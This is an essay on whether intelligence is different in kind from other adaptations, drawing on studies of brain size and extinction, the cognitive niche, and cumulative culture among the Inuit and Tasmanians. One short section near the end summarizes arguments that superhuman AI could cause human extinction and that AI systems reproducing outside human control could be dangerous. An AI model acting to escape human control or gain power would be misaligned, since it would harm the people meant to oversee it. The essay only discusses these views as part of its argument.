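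UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a study by Eric Abelson of 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Here too, species with larger brains were much less likely to die out, except among the largest tenth of species, where brain size made little difference. Yet in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016), Abelson had found that large-brained mammals alive today are more likely to be endangered. He suggests that pressure from humans now outweighs any advantage of a large brain.

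Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals*, point out that studies of living species leave out those that have already gone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region starts with 100 species:

| | Small-brained | Large-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Original species | 50 | 50 |
| Already extinct | 30 | 10 |
| Still alive | 20 | 40 |
| Threatened now | 4 | 14 |
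| Share of living species that are threatened | 20% | 35% |
| Share of original species that are extinct or threatened | 68% | 48% |

Large brains would be associated with a higher risk of extinction among the living species but a lower risk among all 100, so studies of the two groups would reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the species it covered.

Schowanek's team tested this on 210 species of tropical forest mammal. Over the past 130,000 years, species with small brains or long generations were more likely to die out. This fits the idea that a large brain protects a species while the slow breeding that goes with it puts it at risk. When the researchers left out species that had already disappeared, brain size no longer predicted survival. But large brains did not become a disadvantage, so the choice of species explains only part of the conflict. Only 11 of the 210 species had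 died out everywhere, and most of the data came from sites at least partly inside protected areas, where hunting is probably less intense.

How much flexible behaviour helps also depends on the threat. It is most useful when an animal survives its first mistakes and has something else to try, as when a familiar food disappears or the weather turns unusually cold. It is less useful when the first mistake is fatal or when the animal has nowhere left to go, as when an orangutan loses its forest.

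The results for birds fit this division fairly well, since innovation protected them against changes to their habitat but not against hunting. The results for mammals do not fit it. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, published in 2026, found that species with larger brains were at greater risk from farming, building and severe weather as well as from hunting. Some of this may reflect body size, which is hard to separate from brain size, but there is not yet good evidence that large brains protect mammals against habitat loss.

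### How wide the advantage is

These comparisons partly support the claim that intelligence helps in an unusually wide range of environments. Success was associated with large brains or innovation among birds and reptiles that people introduced to new regions, in places with variable temperature or rainfall, and among carnivores over millions of years. No field study of a single species could cover such varied conditions.

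However, the advantage of a large brain seems to disappear when people kill animals faster than the animals can breed. The studies also do not show that large brains help in an unusually wide range of conditions, because migration and fast breeding help birds survive variable conditions too. Most of the studies use brain size to measure intelligence, but a larger brain may reflect a few useful abilities rather than general cognition.

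The comparisons provide much less evidence about whether intelligence changes the course of evolution, because they measure only whether a species survived or spread. The closest evidence is the finding that large-brained birds moved into variable habitats, where selection may then have favoured different traits. In 2003 Nektaria Nicolakakis, Sol and Louis Lefebvre also found that groups of birds with more flexible behaviour contained more species. But wings, or seeds that can survive in seawater, also take organisms to new places, where their descendants may become new species.

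## The argument that general cognition is different in kind

People who give intelligence a special status say that general cognition can stand in for many traits at once. A person can make a boat, a coat or a trap without waiting for fins, fur or claws to evolve. Wings and floating seeds, by contrast, do little except take organisms to new places. They also say that general cognition works much faster than evolution, so other species cannot keep up.

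### The cognitive niche

Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*, gave this argument its best-known form. They start from the fact that nearly all food is part of another organism, which would do better if nothing ate it. (Fruit is the main exception, because many plants benefit when animals scatter their seeds.) Prey evolve shells, speed and poisons, while the animals that eat them evolve stronger jaws, more speed and livers that break down poisons. This arms race can go on for millions of years without either side gaining much.

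Tooby and DeVore think humans can invent new methods of attack faster than other species can evolve defences. An animal inherits most of its defences and cannot grow a new one when it meets a new threat. Methods of attack also evolve slowly, because every intermediate step has to benefit the attacker. But a person can spend all morning digging half a pit trap that catches nothing, because they expect the finished trap to be useful in the evening. Tooby and DeVore call such inventions "surprise" attacks and the way of life based on them the cognitive niche.

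*The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) divides this way of life into cause-and-effect reasoning, cooperation and language, each of which makes the other two more useful. For example, people lose little by sharing knowledge, because they keep a skill they teach, such as fishing, but not a fish they give away.

Pinker's best illustration is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö people of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in deep burrows with several exits. The hunters look for insects around the entrance, a sign that the burrow is in use, and fan smoke into it. They block the other exits where smoke comes out, then listen for the animal and dig. On one hunt they dug several holes and missed. One man then pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo. Some of these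 methods came from earlier generations, but the hunters improvised others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, tells a similar story but emphasizes the range of problems that people have solved. In his account, shells, venom and claws competed for hundreds of millions of years with no overall winner. Then humans, who have none of these, made metal tools, cured diseases and travelled to the Moon.

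Together, these authors' arguments come to roughly this:

1. Most of an animal's food, and most of its rivals and enemies, are organisms that evolve ways to resist it.
2. Those defences change only over generations.
3. An animal that can reason about causes can devise a way round a defence within its own lifetime.
4. The same ability works on many kinds of problem, and so can produce traps, poisons, clothing and boats.
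5. Such an animal can therefore overcome many defences before they have time to change, and escapes the arms races that hold other traits in check.
6. No other trait does this, so general cognition is different in kind.

Tooby and DeVore, and also Pinker, cite the many extinctions that occurred after humans entered new regions as evidence for the fifth step. The last step gets the least support. It goes beyond explaining why humans succeeded and makes a claim about every other trait.

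### How people made acorns edible

Acorns show how the premises fit together. They contain plenty of fat and starch, but many kinds also contain tannins, bitter substances that bind to proteins and make food harder to digest. Cattle that eat too many acorns can die of kidney damage. Deer cope better because they have evolved proteins in their saliva that bind to tannins.

The native peoples of California, many of whom relied on acorns as a staple food, solved the problem outside their bodies:

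1. They dried and shelled the acorns and pounded them into meal, which exposed more of the surface to water.
2. They put the meal in a basket or a basin of sand and poured water through it repeatedly. The water dissolved the tannins and left most of the starch behind.
3. When the meal no longer tasted bitter, they cooked it as porridge or bread.

Suppose that a mutation made an oak's tannins harder to wash out, so that people took fewer of its acorns and the tree left 2% more surviving offspring. With that advantage, the mutation would need about 464 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99%, as calculated earlier for an imaginary clever animal. That is more than 9,000 years if an oak generation lasts 20 years, whereas a cook who found the new acorns too bitter could try hotter water the same afternoon.

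Washing also works against other poisons. Aboriginal Australians used it on the seeds of cycads, palm-like plants whose poison is chemically unrelated to tannins. The proteins in a deer's saliva evolved to deal with tannins and do not have such varied uses.

The case does not show that any one person reasoned out the whole method. Someone may have eaten acorns that had been lying in a stream and noticed that they tasted better. Later cooks could have followed the recipe without knowing why it worked. Those who think general cognition is different in kind disagree with those who credit human success to shared culture about how much each person needs to understand.

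### Thought as selection among ideas

Premise 3 needs an explanation of how a brain could find in an afternoon what evolution might take thousands of years to find. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by variation and selection. A thinker produces many possible solutions without knowing which will work, then keeps the ones that do. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, Campbell was the first to analyse the whole range of such processes, from genetic mutation to scientific models. He later coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" for this approach to knowledge (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evolutionary Epistemology*).

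Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995) discusses Campbell's idea alongside Wolfgang Köhler's experiments on chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920. Köhler hung a banana so high that a chimpanzee could reach it only by stacking boxes and climbing on them. On Campbell's account, an animal can do some of its trial and error in thought before it touches a box.

An obvious objection is that people do not guess at random. An experienced hunter considers only a few sensible places for a trap. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, reply that this guidance, if it is not luck, must come from earlier selection, such as the hunter's past failures. This explains well where the hunter's knowledge came from, but it doesn't show that each new idea is a blind guess. The hunter might use that knowledge to work out a new trap directly. Bickhard and Campbell acknowledge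 that there is no consensus on their account of creative thought, whereas biologists broadly agree that variation and selection explain inherited adaptations.

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, divides organisms into four types, each a subset of the one before:

- **Darwinian creatures** have whatever design they were born with, and selection removes the bad designs.
- **Skinnerian creatures**, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward.
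- **Popperian creatures**, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions against an inner model of the world. In Popper's words, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".
- **Gregorian creatures**, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, above all words.

A made-up example shows how an inner model can help an animal survive. Suppose there are ten ways to cross a river, only one of which works, and each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of killing the animal. A Skinnerian creature that tries them in random order has about a 65% chance of getting across alive. A Popperian creature that can rule out eight of the nine bad routes in its head has a 95% chance. The model has to be accurate, because an animal that rules out the one good route never gets across.

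Dennett thinks humans are probably not the only Popperian creatures, those that can test plans in thought. That ability therefore can't be what sets us apart, even if ours is better. He thinks the main difference is language, because it lets each person use the results of other people's thinking.

Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes Dennett's scheme as a series of ways to realise the same Darwinian pattern on different scales. This supports the claim that intelligence does within a lifetime what selection does over generations. But it makes premise 6 harder to defend, because on this account even simple trial-and-error learning does some of what selection does.

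### The immune system

A mammal's immune system also uses variation and selection within a lifetime, without any thought. Its B cells shuffle segments of their genes, so different cells carry receptors of different shapes. When a new germ arrives, the few cells whose receptors happen to stick to it multiply. Their receptor genes then mutate about a million times faster than other genes, and the cells that stick best keep multiplying. Within a few weeks the animal is producing antibodies that bind the germ much more tightly, and some of the cells survive for years as a kind of memory.

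The immune system can therefore produce a counter within a lifetime, as in premise 3, without reasoning about causes. It can even make antibodies against synthetic chemicals that none of the animal's ancestors encountered. Neither speed nor the ability to handle novelty is unique to cognition.

But antibodies work only by binding to things, so they cannot help an animal keep out the cold or cross a river. Very little acquired immunity passes to the next generation, either. A mother's antibodies protect her young but soon break down, and the young have to build up their own. The case for a difference in kind therefore depends mostly on premise 4, the range of problems that one ability can solve, and on whether solutions outlast the individuals who found them.

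Premise 4 is puzzling because natural selection could not have prepared our ancestors for problems they never faced. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it could not explain human talents for subjects such as mathematics and law. Pinker suggests people reuse abilities that evolved for physical and social problems. We say a meeting "went from" three to four o'clock, as if it had moved through space, and we talk of forcing ourselves to act, as if pushing an object. If reasoning about places and forces also works for time, ownership and causes, a few old abilities could solve many new kinds of problems.

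Pinker adds that abstract reasoning does not come easily. In many societies the only number words have been "one", "two" and "many", and students have to unlearn much of their intuitive physics. Human cognition is therefore general in the sense that people can extend it to new subjects with effort, and often with teaching.

### Opponents that change quickly

Premise 2 is false for many of the organisms that harm us. In good conditions *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, which is 72 generations in a day. The same number of human generations takes about 1,800 years. In 2016 Michael Baym and colleagues grew *E. coli* on a giant dish with bands of increasingly concentrated antibiotic. In less than two weeks the bacteria had spread into a band with about 1,000 times the dose that stopped their ancestors from growing.

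Antibiotic resistance also spreads outside the laboratory. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from under 15% in 1946 to nearly 60% in 1948. Resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019.

Some larger animals also evolve quickly enough to matter. People began using the poison warfarin against rats around 1950, and resistant rats turned up in Scotland before the end of the decade.

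Prey can also learn. In 2021 Hal Whitehead and colleagues used the logbooks of nineteenth-century whaling ships to study sperm whales in the North Pacific. The whalers' success at harpooning the whales they sighted fell by 58% within a few years of their arrival in a region. The drop was too fast for evolution to explain, and the researchers think the whales learned from one another how to escape. The whales had no effective defence against the steamships and explosive harpoons that came later.

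Whether a reasoner wins therefore depends on relative speed. Suppose that people take D years to find a way round a defence, and that the other species then takes T years to evolve an answer. Over the long run, people have a working method for a fraction

T / (T + D)

of the time. If D is 10 years, this comes to 99.9% against an oak that needs 9,000 years, but only 23% against a bacterium that needs three.

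Defenders of the argument can reply that a reasoner can look for a method its opponent can't easily evolve to resist. The measles vaccine has worked since the 1960s, apparently because the virus cannot change the parts the vaccine targets without losing much of its ability to infect people. Clean water protects people from cholera whichever strain is going around. Vaccination campaigns had wiped out smallpox by 1980.

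No immune system could have organised these successes, but they show only that humans win some arms races against microbes, not that we have escaped arms races altogether. Premise 5 holds up much better for large animals and plants that breed slowly.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

If intelligence generally gave one species power over another, we should see smaller versions of human dominance elsewhere. The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds none. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but they do not control leopards or reshape the forest to suit themselves, and leopards sometimes kill them. The essay, written by a self-described non-expert, identifies no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area dominates the rest.

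Field research supports the example. Christophe Boesch reported in 1991 that leopards might be the leading cause of death among the chimpanzees of the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast. Chimpanzees defend one another against leopards, so their intelligence may well help, but it has not made them safe.

The comparison is evidence against the idea that more intelligence always brings more power. It is weaker evidence against Tooby and DeVore, who wrote about an animal that can combine causal reasoning with tools, cooperation and language. They thought great apes had this reasoning only in an early form.

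### A single case

Humans are the only species that has gone far into the cognitive niche, and we are unusual in many other ways. Tooby and DeVore list some other things a clever animal would need. It must have hands that can carry out its plans. Walking upright lets it bring materials together and take the results away. Living in groups makes information easier to get, and meat may supply the energy that a larger brain uses. Humans can also throw hard and accurately, and sweating helps us run long distances in the heat. With only one species to study, nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

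Pinker accepts that the usual statistical comparisons between species are impossible here, and proposes a genetic test instead. If the theory is right, many genes that affect intelligence, language or cooperation should show signs of selection since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A positive result would be good evidence that these traits helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. It would not show that the traits are different in kind, because the genes behind an elephant's trunk should pass a similar test. Pinker himself uses the trunk to show that an extreme trait needs no special evolutionary mechanism.

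General cognition also has drawbacks, as other adaptations do. Pinker cites research on hunter-gatherers in which men did not produce as much food as they ate until they were 18, and did not reach their peak until 32. Such a long apprenticeship is worthwhile only if people live long enough afterwards. Tooby and DeVore describe entry into the cognitive niche as "a matter of degree" that took several million years. Since general cognition seems to have evolved gradually, like other traits, any difference in kind must lie in what it eventually made possible.

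### Defining intelligence as success

Some versions of the argument seem convincing only because the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding argues that people confuse cognitive ability, such as the skills IQ tests measure, with the ability to achieve goals in general. He points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and no more energy would be available. People might improve their machines more quickly, but physical limits would still apply.

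The same confusion can affect claims about species. Under Legg and Hutter's broad definition, any thriving species can count as intelligent. We could then say that the leopard succeeds because it is intelligent at catching chimpanzees.

Tooby and DeVore's account avoids this problem because it specifies an ability, building models of cause and effect. Researchers can test for that ability without knowing how well the animal's species is doing, as Köhler did with his boxes. But the link between intelligence and success then becomes an ordinary factual claim, which evidence from other animals only partly supports.

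### What the authors say about machines

Yudkowsky, Vinding and the forum essay discuss chimpanzees mainly to make arguments about machines. Yudkowsky has compared the gap between future AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that building a superhuman AI with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Vinding rejects the comparison because he thinks humans have already taken a step that no machine could repeat, while the forum essay treats the question as open. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich attribute human dominance to intelligence, especially collective intelligence. But they doubt that competition between AI companies would by itself make machines selfish, since people decide which systems to copy, much as breeders have selected dogs for obedience. They agree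 that AI systems competing and reproducing without human control could be very dangerous. No AI system evolved by natural selection among predators and prey, so AI does not give biologists a second case to study.

### Whether there is a threshold

The most common reply to the leopard example is that intelligence brings modest benefits up to a threshold and enormous ones beyond it, with chimpanzees below the threshold and humans above it. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggest several possible thresholds, including weapons better than any animal's, shelter and stored food, and the ability to add to the knowledge of earlier generations. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans gained two entirely new abilities, symbolic language and the ability to build on their ancestors' technology. Some other animals make simple tools, but in his view only humans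 keep improving them.

A simple model shows how a small difference in ability could have such large effects. Suppose that in each generation a population finds one new solution to its problems, plus one more for every ten it already knows, because old solutions lead to new ones. It also forgets a fixed share of what it knew. The table shows how many solutions it knows if it starts with none.

| Share forgotten each generation | Solutions known after 100 generations | Solutions known after 500 generations |
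|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 11% | 63 | 99 |
| 9% | 170 | 14,400 |

A population that forgets more than 10% eventually stops making progress because it loses old solutions as fast as it finds new ones, while one that forgets less keeps progressing indefinitely. Populations that forget 11% and 9% have almost the same abilities, and after 100 generations the one that forgets 9% knows less than three times as much as the other. After 500 generations, or about 12,500 years for humans, it knows 145 times as much.

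The threshold reply could explain why chimpanzees gain so little from being cleverer than leopards, and why our species existed for so long before it stood out. But if only one species has ever crossed the threshold, much of what the sceptics argue is still true, because intelligence has been an ordinary adaptation in every other species, with the usual benefits and drawbacks.

The reply is also too easy to defend, because anyone can say that an unsuccessful species was below the threshold. A fair test would require setting the threshold before looking at which species succeeded. Some of the suggested thresholds do badly on such a test. *Homo erectus* made stone tools for well over a million years without transforming its surroundings as we have. Neanderthals hunted with spears and died out. Language is harder to test, because speech leaves no fossils.

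Human power has grown most in the last few thousand years, while our brains have changed little. The ability to build on earlier knowledge fits this timing best. Vinding therefore places the great leap between early and modern humans, and attributes it to culture as much as to biology. If he is right, the individual human mind is only part of what is different in kind.

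## Whether human success came from individual intelligence or shared culture

If the ability to build on earlier knowledge is what sets humans apart, individual intelligence may deserve less credit than it usually gets. The best test is how people spread across the Earth before anyone farmed. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, give these approximate dates:

| Years ago | How far people had spread |
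|---|---|
| 60,000–50,000 | Out of Africa into south-west Asia |
| 45,000 | Australia |
| 40,000 | The latitude of Moscow |
| 30,000 | The Arctic Ocean |
| 13,000 | Almost to the southern tip of South America |
| 5,000 | Nearly every habitat on land except Antarctica and some Pacific islands |

Some researchers now put the arrival in Australia much earlier, at about 65,000 years ago, though others dispute this. No other land vertebrate has spread as widely as humans. The people who left Africa were tropical foragers, and within 30,000 years or so their descendants were living on treeless plains where the temperature stayed around −20 °C for months. Genetic changes played a fairly small part in this, and people survived mainly by making clothes, shelters and weapons that suited each place.

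According to the theory of the cognitive niche, they managed this because humans can reason about cause and effect. Boyd and his co-authors agree that humans are probably better at such reasoning than chimpanzees, but argue that "none of us is nearly smart enough" to work out how to live in even one of these habitats. They credit cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people build up over generations by learning from each other and that no individual could invent alone.

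### What a person needs to know in the Arctic

Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who include the Netsilik of King William Island. The average temperature there in winter is between −25 °C and −35 °C. The best clothes were made from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Winter footwear had five layers, and women made it waterproof by using a double stitch and a bone needle that made holes narrower than the thread.

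In winter the Central Inuit lived mainly on seals, which keep holes open in the sea ice so that they can breathe:

1. The hunters chose an area where snow covered the ice, so that seals would not hear their footsteps, and spread out to watch as many holes as possible.
2. Each hunter opened the icy cover of a hole and smelled inside to check that a seal still used it.
3. He felt the shape of the space below with a curved piece of antler, so that he could plan his thrust.
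4. He covered most of the hole with snow and tied a bit of down over the gap that remained.
5. He stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he drove in a harpoon with a detachable head on a line, and held on until the seal tired.

The Inuit needed powerful bows to hunt caribou, but they had no springy wood, only driftwood, horn and antler. A thicker bow is more powerful but also more likely to snap, so the Inuit made short, wide, thin bows that curved forwards when unstrung. They lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches, because wood resists stretching less well than squeezing.

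Each of these methods makes sense once someone explains it. But a newcomer would have to work out dozens of them, many before the first winter.

### The Franklin expedition

Boyd and colleagues support this with what they call the "lost European explorer experiment", in which explorers run out of supplies in a place where local people live well. Their main case is Sir John Franklin's search for the Northwest Passage, the sea route north of Canada. Franklin left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a crew of 128 and food for three years. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ice trapped the ships on 12 September 1846 and did not release them the following summer. The 105 survivors abandoned the ships off King William Island in April 1848 and set out on foot for the mainland, but all of them died.

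The Netsilik had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. Their name for the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived and stayed for two winters. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught his crew to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. The crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage.

Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as Amundsen's, which makes the comparison striking, but they may also have been ill. Researchers have found high levels of lead in their remains, and some traced it to the solder in their food tins. Lead can impair thinking, so the expedition would be a poor test of intelligence if lead had poisoned the whole crew, but that now looks unlikely. Millar, Bowman and Battersby, in *A Re-Analysis of the Supposed Role of Lead* (2014), estimate that lead levels varied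 widely and that at least some of the men would have been little affected. Western University's *Study questions role of lead in Franklin Expedition deaths* describes a later analysis of the men's bones that also casts doubt on the theory. Gizmodo reports on another study that proposes adrenal damage from tuberculosis as a possible cause of the deaths. The men who died after leaving the ships probably died of starvation and exposure, according to The Conversation.

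Group size is a more serious problem. Amundsen's expedition had only seven men. If one seal fed 30 men for a day, to use an invented figure, Franklin's 105 survivors would have needed three or four seals every day, and Amundsen's crew about one every four days. The Central Inuit lived in small groups, and Boyd's team describes their territory as unproductive even by Arctic standards. Even 105 expert hunters might not have been able to live off the land without splitting up. Franklin's men also had tinned food for most of their time in the ice, so they had less reason to learn to hunt seals.

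The case still shows that intelligent adults can starve where others live well. It is weaker evidence of how the Inuit acquired their knowledge, because their ancestors moved north over thousands of years and could adjust to the cold gradually, instead of having to invent everything in two winters.

### The Polar Inuit

The second natural experiment concerns people who had grown up in the Arctic. Two explorers who wintered with the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, Elisha Kane in 1853 and Isaac Hayes in 1861, reported that the Inuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep in heat. They could not hunt caribou, could catch seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the fish in their streams.

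According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit, who knew how to make tools such as kayaks and bows. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so nobody had examples to copy. The survivors remembered that kayaks and bows existed but could not recreate them. In about 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. At first their kayaks resembled the wide ones of Baffin Island, which suggests that they copied the visitors' design rather than reviving their own.

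This is better evidence than Franklin's expedition, because the Polar Inuit were neither new to the Arctic nor too proud to live like Inuit. The dates are less certain than they look, however. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2017) says that researchers thought the Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, lost kayaks before the nineteenth century. If so, the epidemic cannot have been the cause, but the group would have gone without kayaks for more than 40 years. The paper also reports that a kayak discovered in the region in 1921 was more recent than expected, which complicates the story further.

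The Polar Inuit may also have had too little wood for kayak frames. A British expedition acquired one of their sleds in 1818, and it was made entirely of bone. But a shortage of wood would not explain why they stopped building entrance tunnels out of snow.

### Why cheap copying does not help a population

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that if copying others only saves people the effort of working things out themselves, such as how to make a bow, it does not make a population better off in the long run. This result is known as Rogers's paradox, because learning from others seems obviously useful.

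Suppose that the best way to get food changes in one generation out of ten on average. The right method brings in 100 units of food, and an outdated one none. Learners always work out the right method, but doing so uses up 20 units, leaving them with 80. Imitators use up no food and copy a random member of the previous generation. The table shows the long-run averages.

| Share of imitators | Imitators with the right method | Food per imitator | Food per learner | Average for everyone |
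|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| 25% | 87% | 87 | 80 | 82 |
| 56% | 80% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 64% | 64 | 80 | 67 |

The first imitators do very well, because nearly everyone they copy is a learner. As imitators spread, more of them copy other imitators, whose method may be several generations out of date. The population would be best off with a modest share of imitators, but selection keeps raising their share past that point because an imitator still gets more food than a learner. The increase stops at 56%, when both get 80 units, the same amount everyone would get if nobody copied.

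Boyd and colleagues use this result against the cognitive niche theory. Its supporters say that culture saves effort by letting many people use a single discovery, but Boyd and colleagues describe three ways copying can do more than that.

People can copy selectively. In the example, suppose that half of each generation see a clear clue and lose only 5 units working out the right method, while the rest would lose 35. If everyone learned, the average would still be 80. If only the lucky half learn and the rest copy them or their predecessors, the learners get 95 units and the imitators about 82, for an average of 88. Neither group would gain by switching.

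Improvements can also accumulate. A small random change to a fairly good bow has a reasonable chance of improving it, but a large one will probably ruin it. Someone who starts from scratch may never get far in one lifetime, while someone who starts with their uncle's bow can make a few small improvements and pass them on.

Finally, people can copy whoever is most successful, even if they do not know why that person succeeds. A hunter might copy the shape of the best bow in his camp and the sinew lashing used by the best hunter in the next camp. Without inventing anything, he could make a bow better than either original.

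The history of the kayak keel combines all three. When West Greenlanders acquired guns, they found that a kayak veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then tried a half-submerged wooden plate based on the rudders of European ships, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, and hid their rudders below the waterline because they were embarrassed by how crude they were. That position turned out to work well, and others improved the design over the next 50 years.

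### Henrich's model of skill and population size

If knowledge accumulates in populations, its survival may depend on how many people share it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled this mathematically. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average change in skill per generation is

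change = −a + b(0.577 + ln N),

where a is how far a typical copy falls short of the expert, b is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners.

The second part of the formula is the average amount by which the best of N copies exceeds a typical one. If this amount is larger than a, the best learner surpasses the old expert, and the next generation has a better person to copy. If it is smaller, each expert is worse than the last. Variation between copies therefore helps in this model, because it gives the population more lucky successes to choose from.

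Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(a/b − 0.577). If a/b is 7, N is about 616, and a smaller group will gradually lose the skill. The table gives the results for easier and harder skills, with b set to 1.

| Difficulty (a/b) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.26 |
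| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

In the model, a population that falls from 4,000 learners to 800 can keep improving at its easier skills while losing a harder one, even though no individual becomes less intelligent.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He estimated that it had about 800 learners for any given skill when Europeans arrived. The Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool at that time, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 500 years later, while stone tools gradually improved.

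One alternative explanation is that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their climate. Henrich answers by comparing them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. The Fuegians had bows, nets, sewn clothing and several kinds of barbed spear, and they had stayed in touch with larger populations to the north.

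### Critics and later tests

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert available. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if everyone copies a parent or the most common behaviour. They also point out that a group losing a skill could practise more.

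They add that bone points are the only type of artefact that we know the Tasmanians stopped making. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. This is a strong objection, since the model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. Some of the other missing tools may never have reached Tasmania, in which case the Tasmanians did not lose them through isolation.

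Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that children usually learn from their parents first and later copy others who do better. In Henrich's formula, learning partly from parents slows the change in skill but does not alter the number of learners needed. That assumes children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as people who copy the expert, the number needed depends roughly on how many people copy the expert, so a population in which half do so would need to be about twice as large as one in which everyone does. The model would still have a threshold, so the critics' simulations count against it only if hardly anyone copies experts. They leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

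Comparisons between living societies have not settled the matter. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as how risky the environment is. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, one covering 10 groups in Oceania and the other 45 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Henrich's side replies that most of the other studies counted the people in the local group rather than everyone who shares knowledge. A band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may share knowledge with thousands of people, more than an isolated island of 1,000 could. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers measure contact directly.

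Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can control who learns from whom. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they made arrowheads and fishing nets after seeing a demonstration. Larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs. Because the game took less than an hour, it shows that the effect can occur, but not that it caused Tasmanians to lose tools over thousands of years.

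More recent models put more weight on contact between groups. In a simulation of Central African hunter-gatherers, *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* found that even sparse populations could keep complex skills if they learned them from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* suggests that dividing knowledge among specialists may let a society know more in total but makes it more likely to lose some of that knowledge. The Polar Inuit would then have been especially vulnerable if only a few elders knew how to build a kayak. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* describes the evidence from real societies on the effect of population size as mixed, and notes that the effect may be stronger among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

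### Who invents what others copy

Pinker draws the opposite conclusion from the same Arctic inventions. He treats the parkas, kayaks and harpoons of the Inuit as products of the cognitive niche, and sees no need to give cultural evolution a major role beyond "what we call 'history'". In his view, people design tools in their heads, try them out and adjust them, then use language to pass on the results so that others do not have to repeat the work.

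Rogers's example gives Pinker some support, because people can copy a good method only if someone has found it. If everyone imitated and nobody learned on their own, the right method would vanish soon after the environment changed. Jens Reimer knew what problem he wanted to solve and borrowed a solution from a different kind of boat, which is the sort of reasoning Pinker describes. Amundsen also had to judge that the Netsilik knew better than the British navy.

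The two theories make different predictions about how well people understand their own technology. If individual reasoning produced it, at least some users should know why it works. Boyd and colleagues cite Fijian villages where pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain fish. The taboos protect them from species that often carry toxins, but the women give quite different reasons for the taboos. Experiments with puzzle boxes also support the cultural theory. Children who watch an adult open a box copy even the steps that plainly do nothing, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip those steps. Skipping them is more efficient in the experiment, but copying every step is safer when one matters for reasons nobody can see, as with a poisonous food that needs long washing.

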